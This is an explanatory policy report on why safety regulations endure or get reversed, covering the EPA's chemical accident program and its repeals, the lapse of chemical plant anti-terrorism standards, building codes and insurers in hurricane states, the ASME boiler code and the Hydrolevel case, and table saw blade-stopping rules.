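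The EPA's programme covers about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of listed chemicals. The sites include refineries, chemical factories, waterworks that store chlorine and cold stores that use ammonia as a refrigerant. Each site must work out what its worst release could do, record its past accidents and send the EPA a summary of its plans.

Operators of the most dangerous processes face the strictest requirements. They must carry out a process hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and what would prevent it, at least every five years, and audit their own compliance every three years. The EPA's prevention requirements for these processes are almost identical to OSHA's.

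### The 2017 additions

In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing fifteen people, twelve of them first responders. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and the EPA published the resulting rule a week before he left office.

The EPA estimated that its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) would cost about $131 million a year. The rule added three practices meant to prevent accidents. After a serious accident, a plant had to hire an independent auditor, or a team led by one, to check whether it was following the rules. It also had to look for the root causes of any catastrophic release or near miss. Refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers had to study safer alternatives, such as a less toxic chemical or a simpler process, and judge whether each was practicable, but they did not have to adopt any.

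The rule would have done little to prevent the disaster that prompted it. The depot held ammonium nitrate, which the programme did not cover even under the new rule, and federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone started the fire deliberately. But the EPA also based the rule on other accidents, including explosions and fires at refineries in Washington State and California. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, the federal Chemical Safety Board found a lack of rigorous audits.

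### A court stops the delay

The Trump administration postponed the rule three times in its first five months. The first delay lasted a week. The second used a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets the EPA suspend a rule for up to three months while reconsidering it. The EPA then decided that three months was too short and issued a separate rule postponing the whole rule by another 20 months, to February 2019.

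Community groups, 11 states and the United Steelworkers union challenged the last delay, but first had to show that the delay harmed them. The union had about 25,000 members at 350 of the covered chemical plants, and Washington State had spent $370,000 responding to one refinery explosion.

In *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), the D.C. Circuit struck down the delay. The EPA argued that its general power to set effective dates allowed the extra 20 months, but the court held that a general power cannot override a specific three-month limit. The court added that the EPA "may not employ delay tactics to effectively repeal a final rule".

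The court also found the delay arbitrary and capricious. The EPA had not explained why it needed to suspend the rule while reconsidering it. It had said both that the delay would spare plants a substantial burden and that it would change very little. Even if arson in West, Texas, was a reason to rethink accident prevention, it did not justify postponing better coordination with fire crews, who accounted for most of the deaths there.

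The rule took effect in September 2018, but the only major requirement already due was that plants meet local emergency services every year to plan for a release. The audits, root-cause analysis and study of alternatives were not due until March 2021. The court had also said that the EPA could rewrite the rule if it gave adequate reasons. Although the challengers had won their case, the EPA had two and a half years to repeal the main requirements before anyone had to meet them, and it did so in 15 months.

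### Repeal, return and another repeal

The December 2019 repeal removed all three prevention practices and a duty to give the public information about a plant's hazards on request. The EPA kept the yearly coordination, which had "worked well" according to its *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2019). That requirement was already in force, which probably helped it survive because the agency had some experience to judge it by. But the EPA also kept emergency drills and exercises that plants had not yet had to carry out, though it loosened some of them and moved the first tabletop exercises from 2021 to December 2026.

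Cost explains more of the pattern. Of the $88 million a year that the EPA expected to save, $70 million came from dropping the study of safer alternatives. The agency added that this could not affect safety, because plants had never had to act on the study's results.

The Biden administration addressed that objection in March 2024. It restored the three practices and required some refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one practicable protective measure after each study, such as a blast wall or a safer design. The requirement covered plants within a mile of a similar plant, refineries using hydrogen fluoride (a gas that can kill at 30 parts per million) and plants that had an accident since their last hazard analysis. The EPA could do this because Congress had not overturned the 2017 rule under the Congressional Review Act, which would have barred the agency from issuing a similar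 one.

Requiring plants to act on the studies also made the rule much more expensive. The protective measures accounted for about $169 million of its $257 million annual cost, according to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), in which the second Trump administration proposed to undo most of the 2024 changes. The EPA, which had objected in 2019 that the study did not lead to any action, now objected to the cost of the resulting measures.

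| Practice | First deadline | Outcome | Second deadline | February 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit after an accident | March 2021 | Repealed in 2019 | May 2027 | Repeal, or keep for ten years at plants with two accidents in five years |
| Root-cause analysis after an accident | March 2021 | Repealed in 2019 | May 2027 | No change listed |
| Study of safer alternatives | March 2021 | Repealed in 2019 | May 2027 | New processes only |
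| Adopting a protective measure | None | Not in the 2017 rule | May 2027 | Repeal |
| Hazard information on request | March 2021 | Repealed in 2019 | May 2027 | Replace with an EPA website |
| Yearly planning with emergency services | March 2018 | In force from September 2018 and kept | Already in force | Not a target |

The proposal was still pending in the autumn of 2026. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2024 rule therefore remains law, but plants do not have to comply with most of its requirements, including the restored root-cause analysis, until 10 May 2027. Root-cause analysis may survive this time, since the EPA cites it as a reason why not every accident calls for an outside audit.

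### What plants did anyway

There is little evidence on how many plants adopted the practices voluntarily. In 2019 the EPA said many "may already use" root-cause analysis, but gave no figure. In 2026 it asked companies whether they had already spent money on the 2024 rule, so it evidently did not know.

Some refineries have replaced hydrogen fluoride with safer substances. Chevron announced in 2021 that it had started up the first commercial unit of one new type, although no federal rule then required it even to study the alternatives. New Jersey law requires a similar study. Some plants have also had independent audits because they agreed to them in settlements with the EPA, which reports a clear benefit in those cases. Like the diesel decrees, each settlement binds only one company.

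The EPA counts 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall of 45%. It gives these figures for all covered plants in one place and only for those with the most dangerous processes in another, so their scope is unclear. The number of registered sites fell by only about 7% over the same period, so closures cannot explain much of the decline.

Other counts look worse. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that hazardous releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years, though that count may cover different sites. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* reports 113 deaths in more than 2,800 incidents at covered plants since 2004. Earthjustice is an interested party because its lawyer argued the 2018 case for the community groups.

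These figures cannot show whether outside audits or studies of alternatives prevent accidents, because the federal requirements for them were never in force.

### The case against the added rules

Industry groups argued that the additions would burden thousands of well-run plants to reach a few bad ones, and the EPA under Trump agreed. From 2007 to 2016, at least 90% of covered plants reported no accidents, while fewer than 2% had nearly half of the accidents. The EPA preferred to inspect the plants with poor records and require audits or safer technology from them case by case.

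The agency also doubts that the protective measures are worth their cost. Accidents at the plants that would have to adopt them caused an average of $278 million in damage a year, and the measures would need to prevent about 60% of that damage to cover their cost. That calculation leaves out some kinds of harm, but 60% is still a lot to expect. Changing a process can also create new hazards that the operator does not yet understand.

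The complaint about burdening good plants is weaker against the 2024 rule than against the 2017 one, because the 2024 rule was aimed at plants with more than their share of accidents. The 662 plants that would have to adopt protective measures are only about 6% of those covered, but they had 27% of the accidents with effects beyond the plant between 2014 and 2023. The EPA points out that most of these accidents happened at plants that would not have to adopt the measures. The 662 plants' share is also high partly because a recent accident is one of the things that puts a plant in the group.

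Dealing with bad plants one at a time also requires an agency that brings cases, and the EPA has been pulling back from enforcement since 2025. Inspectors usually arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas the study of alternatives was supposed to happen before that.

The audits cost at most $7.5 million a year, and cost was never the main problem with them. Industry groups doubted there were enough qualified outside auditors. The EPA says it has no data showing that audits under a general rule would improve compliance, though it concedes that some plants audit themselves poorly.

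The data are missing partly because the requirements were reversed before they applied. State experience has not filled the gap. In 2019 the EPA found that places that required something like the study of alternatives did not have lower accident rates. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey, with no more than two accidents a year in the relevant industries, had too few to support a conclusion. The EPA now also argues that the audit requirement should be repealed because its own reversals on who needs an audit have left companies uncertain.

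### Why the older programme lasted

Congress ordered the base programme in the Clean Air Act, which requires covered plants to have a hazard assessment, a programme to prevent releases and a response plan, so the EPA could not abolish these by itself. The EPA based its additions on its general power to write accident rules, which also allows it to remove them if it explains why.

OSHA's standard also protects the base programme from repeal. If the EPA dropped its prevention rules for the most dangerous processes, OSHA would still require nearly the same measures at most of those plants, so repeal would save them little. The additions had no OSHA counterpart, and both Trump administrations cited that mismatch as a reason to remove them.

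Plants had also built the older requirements into their work over two decades, while most had spent little or nothing on the new ones. The 2012 mercury limits differed from the 2024 ones in the same way. However, it is not known whether the base programme would survive a determined attempt to repeal it. Neither Trump administration tried, and in 2019 the EPA credited the programme with the long fall in accidents.

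Long deadlines made the added requirements much easier to reverse. In 2017 the EPA gave plants more than four years to begin outside audits, which is longer than a presidential term. The 2024 rule allowed three years and came out ten months before a change of president. Plants needed time to train staff and find auditors, but the delay gave an administration opposed to the rule time to repeal it before any company had complied and had a reason to defend it. Workers, neighbours and state governments had the most to gain from the rule. They could sue over an unlawful delay, but they could not refuse to do business with a plant that had no audit, as an insurer or a large customer could.

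### A security programme that expired

Some companies feared that giving the public more information about plants would help terrorists choose targets. A separate federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), was meant to protect plants from attack, but it expired in July 2023 without being repealed.

Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006 with an expiry date and then renewed them several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. Chemical trade associations had wanted Congress to renew it, but two years later Congress had still not done so.

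The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, had to stop inspecting the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites it covered. It had been making about 160 inspections a month. It also stopped checking the names of workers and visitors with access to sensitive areas, about 9,000 a month, against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies no longer had to report their holdings of dangerous chemicals to the agency or follow the security plans it had approved.

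The agency urged companies to keep their protections and still offered voluntary advice. Fences and cameras probably stayed, since companies had already paid for them. It is harder to know whether guards and drills continued, because inspectors can no longer require access. Companies could not continue the watchlist checks on their own, because the government controls the list.

Most laws stay in force when Congress does nothing, but CFATS had an expiry date and needed a new vote to continue. One senator's objection was enough to stop it from being renewed in time. An expiry date can be useful because it makes legislators review a programme that may have stopped working. Under the EPA's second option, however, independent audits would end after ten years unless a later administration wrote a new rule, even if the data collected by then showed that they worked.

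## Building codes in hurricane and fire risk: insurers, model codes and state legislatures

Home insurers pay when a roof comes off, and they can refuse to cover a house with a weak roof or charge more for it. This gives them both a motive and a means to keep building rules strict, but their record is mixed. In Alabama they have helped to put stronger roofs on thousands of houses. But most states refused to require sprinklers in new homes, although the insurers' research institute endorsed them, and in 2023 North Carolina blocked updates to its residential code over the institute's objections.

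### From model code to law

Most American rules for building houses start as the International Residential Code. The International Code Council, a private body, publishes a new edition of this model code every three years. By 2009, the state or its localities had adopted the code in 48 states. Usually a state council reviews the new edition, deletes or amends the provisions it dislikes, and adopts the rest. Cities and counties then issue permits and send inspectors.

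The president has no part in any of these steps. A new administration has no national code for site-built houses to repeal, although the federal government can influence states through grants. A state legislature can overrule its code council with one bill and stop cities from adopting stricter codes.

Building codes mostly apply to new construction, so a change in the rules has a delayed effect. If a state weakens a strict code, the houses already built under it keep their metal roof straps and stay strong, but those built under the weaker rules may stay weak for decades.

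### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in south Florida in August 1992, damaged about 100,000 more and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions* (The Journalist's Resource). The damage showed that building practices and code enforcement had been getting worse for 20 years.

Florida responded with a statewide code, in force from March 2002. It replaced every local code and required licensed inspectors, as the International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* describes. The code is meant to hold a house together in high wind. Builders must nail the roof deck down firmly and use metal connectors to tie the roof to the walls and the walls to the foundation. Where the wind is likely to carry debris, windows must resist impact or have shutters. Wind that gets in through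 a broken window pushes the roof up from inside.

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) measured how Florida's change to a statewide code affected insured losses. It compared houses built before and after the change, using claims from 2001 to 2010 that covered about an eighth of the state's homes. To separate the code's effect from the weather's, it used the speed and duration of the wind in 18 tropical cyclones. *Building for Disaster*, by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, reports that houses built to the code suffered 53% less damage and were less likely to have a claim at all, which together reduced losses by 72%.

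An earlier version of the study estimated that the code added $1.66 per square foot to the cost of building, or $3,254 for an average new house. The published paper found that each extra dollar saved about $6 in losses and that the code paid for itself in about eight years. The estimates all put the savings above the cost, but they vary widely. The earlier version found a saving of $2.37 per dollar over 50 years, and the researchers' estimates from different samples ranged from $2.67 to $7.93. Seven hurricanes struck Florida during the decade they studied, so a quieter period would show smaller savings. Counting avoided deaths and injuries, which the researchers left out, would increase the benefit.

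Most of the savings go to the people who own and insure the house over the following decades. The builder pays the extra cost upfront and has to recover it in the sale price. That is probably why builders can oppose a rule whose savings cover its cost well within the length of a mortgage.

The code originally exempted Florida's Panhandle from some of the costlier protections against flying debris, partly because people thought violent hurricanes were less likely there. That assumption proved wrong in the storms of 2004 and 2005. Simmons and Czajkowski (2019) found that some Panhandle cities then began to improve their codes voluntarily, but the greatest improvement began when the state ended the exemption in 2007.

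### Grades and discounts

Insurers can reward strict building rules without writing them. Since 1995 the Insurance Services Office, a company that pools insurers' data, has graded communities from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on their building codes and how well they enforce them. Insurers can take the grade into account when they set premiums, so residents of a town with lax inspection may pay more for insurance.

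Enforcement seems to matter. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (2017) found that good local administration reduced Florida's wind losses by 15% to 25% beyond the effect of the statewide code. But a grade is a poorly targeted incentive for builders, because it applies to the whole community, including houses others built decades ago.

Insurance discounts are more precise when they are based on the particular house. One basis for such a discount is FORTIFIED, a voluntary building standard run by the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), a research body funded partly by property insurers. To earn the standard's roof certificate, a house must have stronger roof nailing and edges and a sealed roof deck that keeps rain out if the shingles blow off. An independent evaluator checks the work.

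Alabama has gone furthest in rewarding certification financially. State law requires insurers to give certified houses discounts of up to 50% on the wind part of the premium, as MarketBeat's *Alabama study reveals hurricane resilience programs are paying off for homeowners* reports. The state also funds grants for new roofs with roughly $10 million a year from taxes and fees on insurers. The discount appears in insurers' prices but depends on a law that the legislature could repeal.

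### The claims from Hurricane Sally

Hurricane Sally reached Gulf Shores, Alabama, in September 2020 as a strong Category 2 storm. The state's insurance department commissioned the University of Alabama to study the insurance claims from the storm, and summarises the results in *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows* (2025).

Almost a quarter of the more than 40,000 insured houses in the study had FORTIFIED certificates, but those houses accounted for only 9% of the claims. WBHM's *Alabama study reveals hurricane resilience programs are paying off for homeowners* reports that claims on certified houses were 55% to 74% less frequent and 14% to 40% smaller on average, depending on the level of certification. The researchers estimated that insurers would have paid out about $112 million less, a saving of 75%, if every affected house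 in the two coastal counties had met the standard.

Certified roofs did substantially better than roofs on houses built to an identical code without the certificate (Powell 2025). If the written requirements were the same, the most likely explanation is that someone had checked that the builders of the certified roofs followed them.

Owners chose to get certified, however, and those who did may also maintain their houses better, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. The department that commissioned the study also runs the grant programme. Results from a Category 2 storm also cannot establish how the roofs would perform in a hurricane like Andrew. But the Oklahoma Insurance Department quotes the study's leader as saying that the results match laboratory tests, which owners' maintenance could not have affected.

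### Raising prices or leaving

Alabama's programme came after private insurers stopped selling wind cover in the south of the state following Hurricane Ivan in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane-Resistant Building Code Helped Protect Alabama from Sally’s Winds*. People who could still get cover paid very high premiums, and some gave up their insurance.

Home insurance policies usually last a year, so an insurer that thinks houses are becoming riskier can raise its price at the next renewal, if the state regulator allows it, or decline to renew. Both options are quicker than persuading a legislature to change the building code, but they don't strengthen the house, which may stand for 50 years.

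In 2007, North Carolina's Building Code Council resisted a model-code rule that would have required shutters, plywood panels or shatter-resistant windows on new homes up to about 25 miles inland. Claims Journal (2007) reported that existing rules covered only new homes within 1,500 feet of the ocean. Council members said the requirement would price people out of the market. At the time, regulators were considering higher insurance rates for thousands of coastal residents.

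More recently, two insurance associations in North Carolina have paid for stronger roofs themselves. By June 2024, their grants had produced more than 8,500 certified roofs that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Busy Hurricane Season Could Test North Carolina’s ‘Weakened’ Building Codes, Experts Say* (2024). An analysis found 35% fewer claims and 23% lower losses per building after recent hurricanes. The grants give insurers some of the benefit of a stricter code, but only for the roofs they fund.

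### Sprinklers in new homes

In autumn 2008, members of the International Code Council voted to require fire sprinklers in all new one- and two-family houses and townhouses. The requirement appeared in the 2009 edition of the model code, and builders then opposed it in the states.

By July 2019, 46 states had removed the sprinkler requirement for one- and two-family houses, according to *Fire Sprinkler Mandates* (2019) by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB). About half the states removed it by legislation, and most of the others did so when their councils adopted the code. In 20 of the 46, cities could still require sprinklers. New York and Massachusetts kept the requirement only for tall or very large houses. Only California and Maryland kept it in full, and they were still the only two in 2025.

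ProPublica's *Fire Fight* found that industry groups had helped defeat sprinkler mandates in at least 25 states, and that Texas's ban on such mandates was retroactive and overturned at least one city's plan. JLC's *State Legislators Deal Blow to Residential-Sprinkler Codes* reports that Iowa and New Hampshire had already adopted the requirement when their legislatures removed it. Florida also deleted the sprinkler section, despite its strict wind code.

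Firefighters and sprinkler manufacturers supported sprinkler requirements. The evidence that sprinklers save lives is strong, although much of it comes from interested parties. *Maryland Leads by Example* (2025), published by the sprinkler industry's trade association, NFSA, reports one death per 1,421 home fires with working sprinklers and one per 104 without. Houses with sprinklers tend to be newer, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

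Builders argued that modern houses were already safe enough that sprinklers weren't worth the cost. A Virginia builders' official told the Center for Public Integrity (*Builders fight proposed home sprinkler requirement*) that sprinkler makers were trying to change the code "to benefit their own industry". There is some support for the argument about newer houses. ProPublica searched state records for fires in homes built without sprinklers since the start of 2009 and found two deaths and dozens of injuries. It warned that there was no reliable national source, and that modern construction can make new homes more vulnerable to fire. The number of such deaths should also grow as those houses age and more are built.

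Insurers favoured sprinklers. Their research institute endorsed the requirement, according to Builder's *Debate Over Sprinklers in New Homes Becomes a Hot Issue*, but fire service groups led the lobbying. Insurers' discounts for sprinklers were also small. A fact sheet from New York's volunteer firefighters, FASNY (2025), says most companies take 5% off the fire part of the premium. If a family pays $800 a year for that part, it saves $40 a year, and a $4,000 sprinkler system would take a century to pay for itself. Alabama's wind discounts can be many times larger.

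The discount may be small because home policies mostly cover the building and its contents, while sprinklers are valuable mainly because they save lives. Insurers therefore saved little money from the benefit that mattered most to firefighters.

South Carolina dropped the sprinkler standard despite a warning to legislators in a state analysis that doing so could raise premiums for new and existing homes in 108 communities, depending on how each insurer set its rates (Insurance Journal, 2010).

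### North Carolina's freeze

North Carolina's code council spent two years preparing an update based on the 2021 model code. Most of the dispute over it was about energy efficiency, but the update also included a new inspection of sheathing, the boards or panels under a house's outer surface. Whether a wall or roof holds in high wind can depend on how builders fasten these panels.

Emails described in WUNC's *How the home building industry got a bill* (2023) show that lobbyists for the North Carolina Home Builders Association spent months drafting House Bill 488 with legislative staff and the chief sponsor, Mark Brody, a home builder. The association spent $346,458 on lobbying that year. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the bill in July 2023, and the legislature overrode the veto in August.

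The association, citing a survey of eight builders, said the update would add $20,400 to the cost of an average house. A federal laboratory estimated $4,763 to $6,057 and said lower energy bills would repay that within a few years. The builders' lobbyist, Steven Webb, made a broader and more reasonable complaint that each interest group asks for one modest addition and together the additions make houses expensive.

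The law's express bans on new energy, heating and fuel gas rules expired on 1 January 2026, according to the legislature's own staff (Marsilio, 2023, *House Bill 488*). Press reports and the governor instead say the law froze the code until 2031. That later date probably comes from a 2013 law that moved most code updates from every three years to every six, which lengthens the wait after a missed update.

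The ban on sheathing inspections is also narrower than some critics suggested. It covers routine inspections only where the design wind speed is below 140 miles per hour, so it does not apply to the windiest parts of the coast.

The most durable change may be in who writes the code, because a council that sympathises with builders can go on rejecting updates after a temporary ban expires. The law created a separate council for residential rules, with members chosen by the legislature as well as the governor. Port City Daily's *Firefighters raise safety concerns after lawmakers override veto of lobbyist-crafted building code* (2024) reports that all six of the legislature's first appointees belonged to the builders' association, and that one had been its registered lobbyist until 2023. A second law, passed over another veto in 2024, barred regulators from requiring sprinklers in buildings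 with three or four homes. It requires fire-resistant walls between the homes instead.

Fire marshals, design groups and former federal emergency officials opposed North Carolina's 2023 bill, as did the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS). Its head, Roy Wright, compared skipping the sheathing inspection to trusting a carmaker's word that the brakes work. The elected insurance commissioner, Mike Causey, wanted legislators to "listen to all sides on this, not just the home builders". But the insurers had little leverage over the legislature, because higher premiums would come later and homeowners would pay them. When IBHS next rated hurricane-prone states on their building codes, North Carolina lost three points but stayed in eighth place.

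Nor could the insurers go to court over a badly explained decision, as they had over airbags, because a legislature needs only the votes.

The update that survived, North Carolina's 2024 code, was due to take effect in January 2025, but legislators postponed it several times, partly because of the recovery from Hurricane Helene. Under the latest postponement, it takes effect a year after the fire marshal certifies that it is ready (North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal, 2025, *North Carolina Delays Implementation of 2024 State Building Code*). In January 2027 both code councils will move to the state's Department of Labor (Eastwood, 2026, *Changes To Affect Building Permit Fees In N.C*).

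### Federal money

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave North Carolina a financial reason to update its code, because its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities grant programme scored applications lower if they came from states with outdated codes. *North Carolina Faces the Effects After Republican Legislators Blocked Resilient Building Codes* (2024), from the Governor's Office, blamed the 2023 law for the loss of an estimated $70 million in one year, roughly the fall from $102 million in 2023 to $30 million in 2024. The state had received only $58 million in 2022, though, so the law may not explain the whole drop.

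In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the programme. A group of states sued, and that December a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful and ordered the administration to restore the programme. In the meantime, a state deciding whether to update its building code could not count on the update improving its chance of a grant.

A federal flood standard has been reversed far more often than state building codes have. It required builders of federally funded projects to allow for higher floods than the usual rules did. President Obama introduced it by executive order in 2015, Trump revoked it in 2017, Biden restored it in 2021, and Trump revoked it again in January 2025.

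### Freezes in other states

Both Republican and Democratic state legislatures have paused building code changes. California, where Democrats hold large majorities, barred most changes to state and local residential standards from October 2025 to June 2031, with exceptions for emergencies and wildfire protection. The law also lets a developer keep building from an approved model home under the same code for up to ten years, according to NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025).

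In 2026 Connecticut's legislature voted unanimously to skip from the 2024 model codes to the 2030 ones (NAHB, 2026). The state can still make emergency additions, and a report due by January 2029 will examine the effects of the pause. In both states builders lobbied for the change and legislators wanted cheaper housing. The case for cheaper housing is harder for insurers to answer than hostility to regulation, because their premiums add to the cost of housing.

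A freeze stops a state from removing requirements as well as adding them. California's code already required sprinklers in new homes when the freeze began, so the state's code writers generally cannot remove that requirement before June 2031.

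## Boilers and table saws: what engineers' standards can and cannot hold in place

A state legislature can overrule the engineers who write a model building code, and several have done so. The American code for steam boilers also comes from a private body of engineers, but it has been in use since 1915 and nearly every state has made it law. Table saws have a private standard too, but the people who vote on it refused to require a blade that stops when it touches a finger, although Americans have been able to buy saws with this feature since 2004. In 2025 the federal government dropped its own attempt to require it.

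### From Brockton to a national code

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The factory employed more than 400 people. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the roof and all four floors collapsed and the building burned with workers trapped under the wreckage. The New England Historical Society says the factory had just switched off its newer boiler for maintenance and gone back to an old one. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880, puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured.

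According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. It limited boiler pressure, with a maximum of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and covered parts such as plugs and rivets. Other states could write their own rules, so manufacturers might have to build the same boiler in several versions. ASME offered a single code instead. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages. By 1984, 46 states and the ten Canadian provinces had written the code into law.

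Explosions had been common before then. *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), by the pipe-fabrication contractor J.F. Ahern, puts the American total at more than 2,000 between 1880 and 1890. That figure is rough, and there seems to be no consistent count from then to the present. Explosions have certainly become much rarer, partly because of the code, but also because of better steel, welding in place of rivets, and the electric motors that replaced steam engines in most factories.

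### How a boiler is built, stamped and inspected

Suppose a hospital orders a steam boiler from a manufacturer with an ASME certificate. ASME grants the certificate after reviewing how the firm controls the quality of its work. Under ASME's *Rules for Overpressure Protection* (2021), a firm without a certificate may not describe its products as ASME certified. The manufacturer's engineers choose materials the code allows and use its formulas to calculate how thick each part must be.

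An outside inspector, often from an insurance company, checks the design documents and visits during construction. The inspector must hold a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the chief boiler inspectors of states, provinces and some large cities. Near the end of construction, the manufacturer fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure to one and a half times the maximum allowed in operation, while the inspector looks for leaks. If the boiler passes, the manufacturer stamps it with the ASME mark, and the inspector signs a report on its construction. The manufacturer usually files that report with the National Board, where later inspectors can look it up.

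In most states the hospital then needs an operating certificate. An inspector from the state or from the hospital's insurer examines the boiler regularly, typically every year if it runs at high pressure. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, built its business on insuring boilers and employing the engineers who inspect them. Because the insurer would have to pay for an explosion, it has its own reason to inspect carefully.

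No single official can end all of these requirements and inspections. If a governor dismissed the state's inspectors, the insurers' inspectors would keep working. A legislature that repealed the boiler law would probably not change how firms build boilers, because they sell the same models in other states. The president does not write the code or issue the certificates. But an uninsured owner in a state without inspectors could still run a boiler that nobody had checked.

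The boiler code has not faced an attack like the one on airbags, so its age alone does not prove that it would survive one. Most disputes have been about what the code covers. In *Industrial Commission of Utah v. Mor-Flo Industries*, state officials ordered the removal of a heater under Utah's boiler code. The manufacturer argued that it was a water heater, which the code exempted, even when people used it to heat rooms. A National Board official testified for the state.

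### The letter about Hydrolevel

Many laws and buyers rely on the boiler code, so a brief ASME interpretation of it can ruin a product. The Justice Department had already sued ASME and the National Board under antitrust law over how they certified and registered boilers. That case ended in a 1972 judgment by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which both bodies accepted without admitting wrongdoing.

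A worse abuse began in 1971. McDonnell and Miller dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which turn off a boiler's burner before it runs dry. A small company, Hydrolevel, had started selling a rival cutoff with a time delay. James, a McDonnell and Miller vice-president, sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, was a vice-president of Hartford Steam Boiler.

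The two men had dinner with other McDonnell and Miller executives. A lawyer in the case told the U.S. Supreme Court that the group discussed how to get a useful answer from ASME. McDonnell and Miller then sent ASME an innocent-looking question about cutoffs with a time delay. Hardin helped prepare the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell and Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

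In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable because the members had acted with its apparent authority, although ASME itself had neither planned the scheme nor profited from it. The majority described ASME as "in reality an extra-governmental agency". The ruling gave standards bodies a financial reason to police their members. The case also shows that an insurer's seat on a committee does not guarantee good faith, since an executive of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler took part in the scheme.

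### A saw that stops on contact

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. The SawStop system, which Stephen Gass developed in 1999, puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Wood barely affects the signal, but a person's touch changes it at once because the human body conducts electricity. A brake then stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The user usually has to replace the brake cartridge and the blade afterward. Very wet wood can also trigger the brake, so users can switch the system off for a cut.

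The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)'s *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) describes tests on SawStop and a rival system from Bosch. The CPSC pushed an artificial finger into a spinning blade at one metre per second. With either system, the blade cut no deeper than 2.8 millimetres. A cut deeper than about 4 millimetres is likely to need specialist treatment.

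American emergency rooms treated about 30,000 people a year for table-saw blade injuries from 2010 to 2021. Consumer Reports (2024) calculated an average of about 87 people a day from 2004 to 2020. A closer study of injuries in 2017 put that year's figure at 26,500, including about 2,800 amputations, and the CPSC estimated that clinics and other hospital departments treated another 22,700 people.

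### Why the industry standard left it out

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a safety testing organisation, publishes the voluntary standard for table saws. In 2007 UL strengthened the standard to require a new type of removable blade guard, and a metal plate behind the blade that keeps the cut wood from pinching it, on all new saws by January 2010. Neither works when removed, and users often remove them because a guard can block their view or get in the way of certain cuts. In the 2017 study, the guard was off in 22 of 25 accidents on saws with the new type, about the same proportion as with the old type.

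UL put a blade-stopping requirement to a vote in 2015 and again in 2016. Both votes failed, although CPSC staff wrote in support (CPSC 2016). The National Consumers League, which wanted a mandatory rule, blamed an industry bloc that controlled UL's panel, which had almost no consumer members. SawStop alleged in court that manufacturers had conspired to boycott its technology and to corrupt the standard. A federal appeals court let the boycott claim go forward but found no plausible case of a plot to manipulate the standard, according to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). Even without a plot, each manufacturer had its own reason to vote no, because a requirement would have raised the price of its cheapest saws and might have left it paying royalties to a competitor.

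### The law that makes the Commission wait

In 1981 Congress told the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard whenever the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most firms were likely to follow it. To issue a mandatory rule, the agency must find that one of those conditions is not met. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

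This is defensible because manufacturers know their products and a private committee can often act sooner than an agency. But the law also rewards an industry for making a modest improvement, because the agency then has to wait for evidence that the improvement was not enough.

Table saws show how long that can take. Gass and two colleagues petitioned for a federal requirement in April 2003. The Commission granted the petition in July 2006, although one commissioner wanted to wait for the results of the industry's efforts (Nord, 2006, *Statement of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord on the Vote on Petition*). It did not formally begin work on a rule until October 2011. It proposed one in May 2017, then collected more data and published a revised proposal in November 2023, after a vote of three to one. By then it had 12 years of injury figures, which showed no clear decline since the new guards arrived.

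Even that evidence was open to dispute, because the 2017 study found that saws without the new guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone as saws with them. The CPSC trusted the flat trend more than this finding, because careful people may be more likely to own newer saws and the type of guard was unknown in a fifth of cases. The trend shows that the guards left a large problem unsolved, though they may still have prevented some injuries.

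### The cost and patent objections

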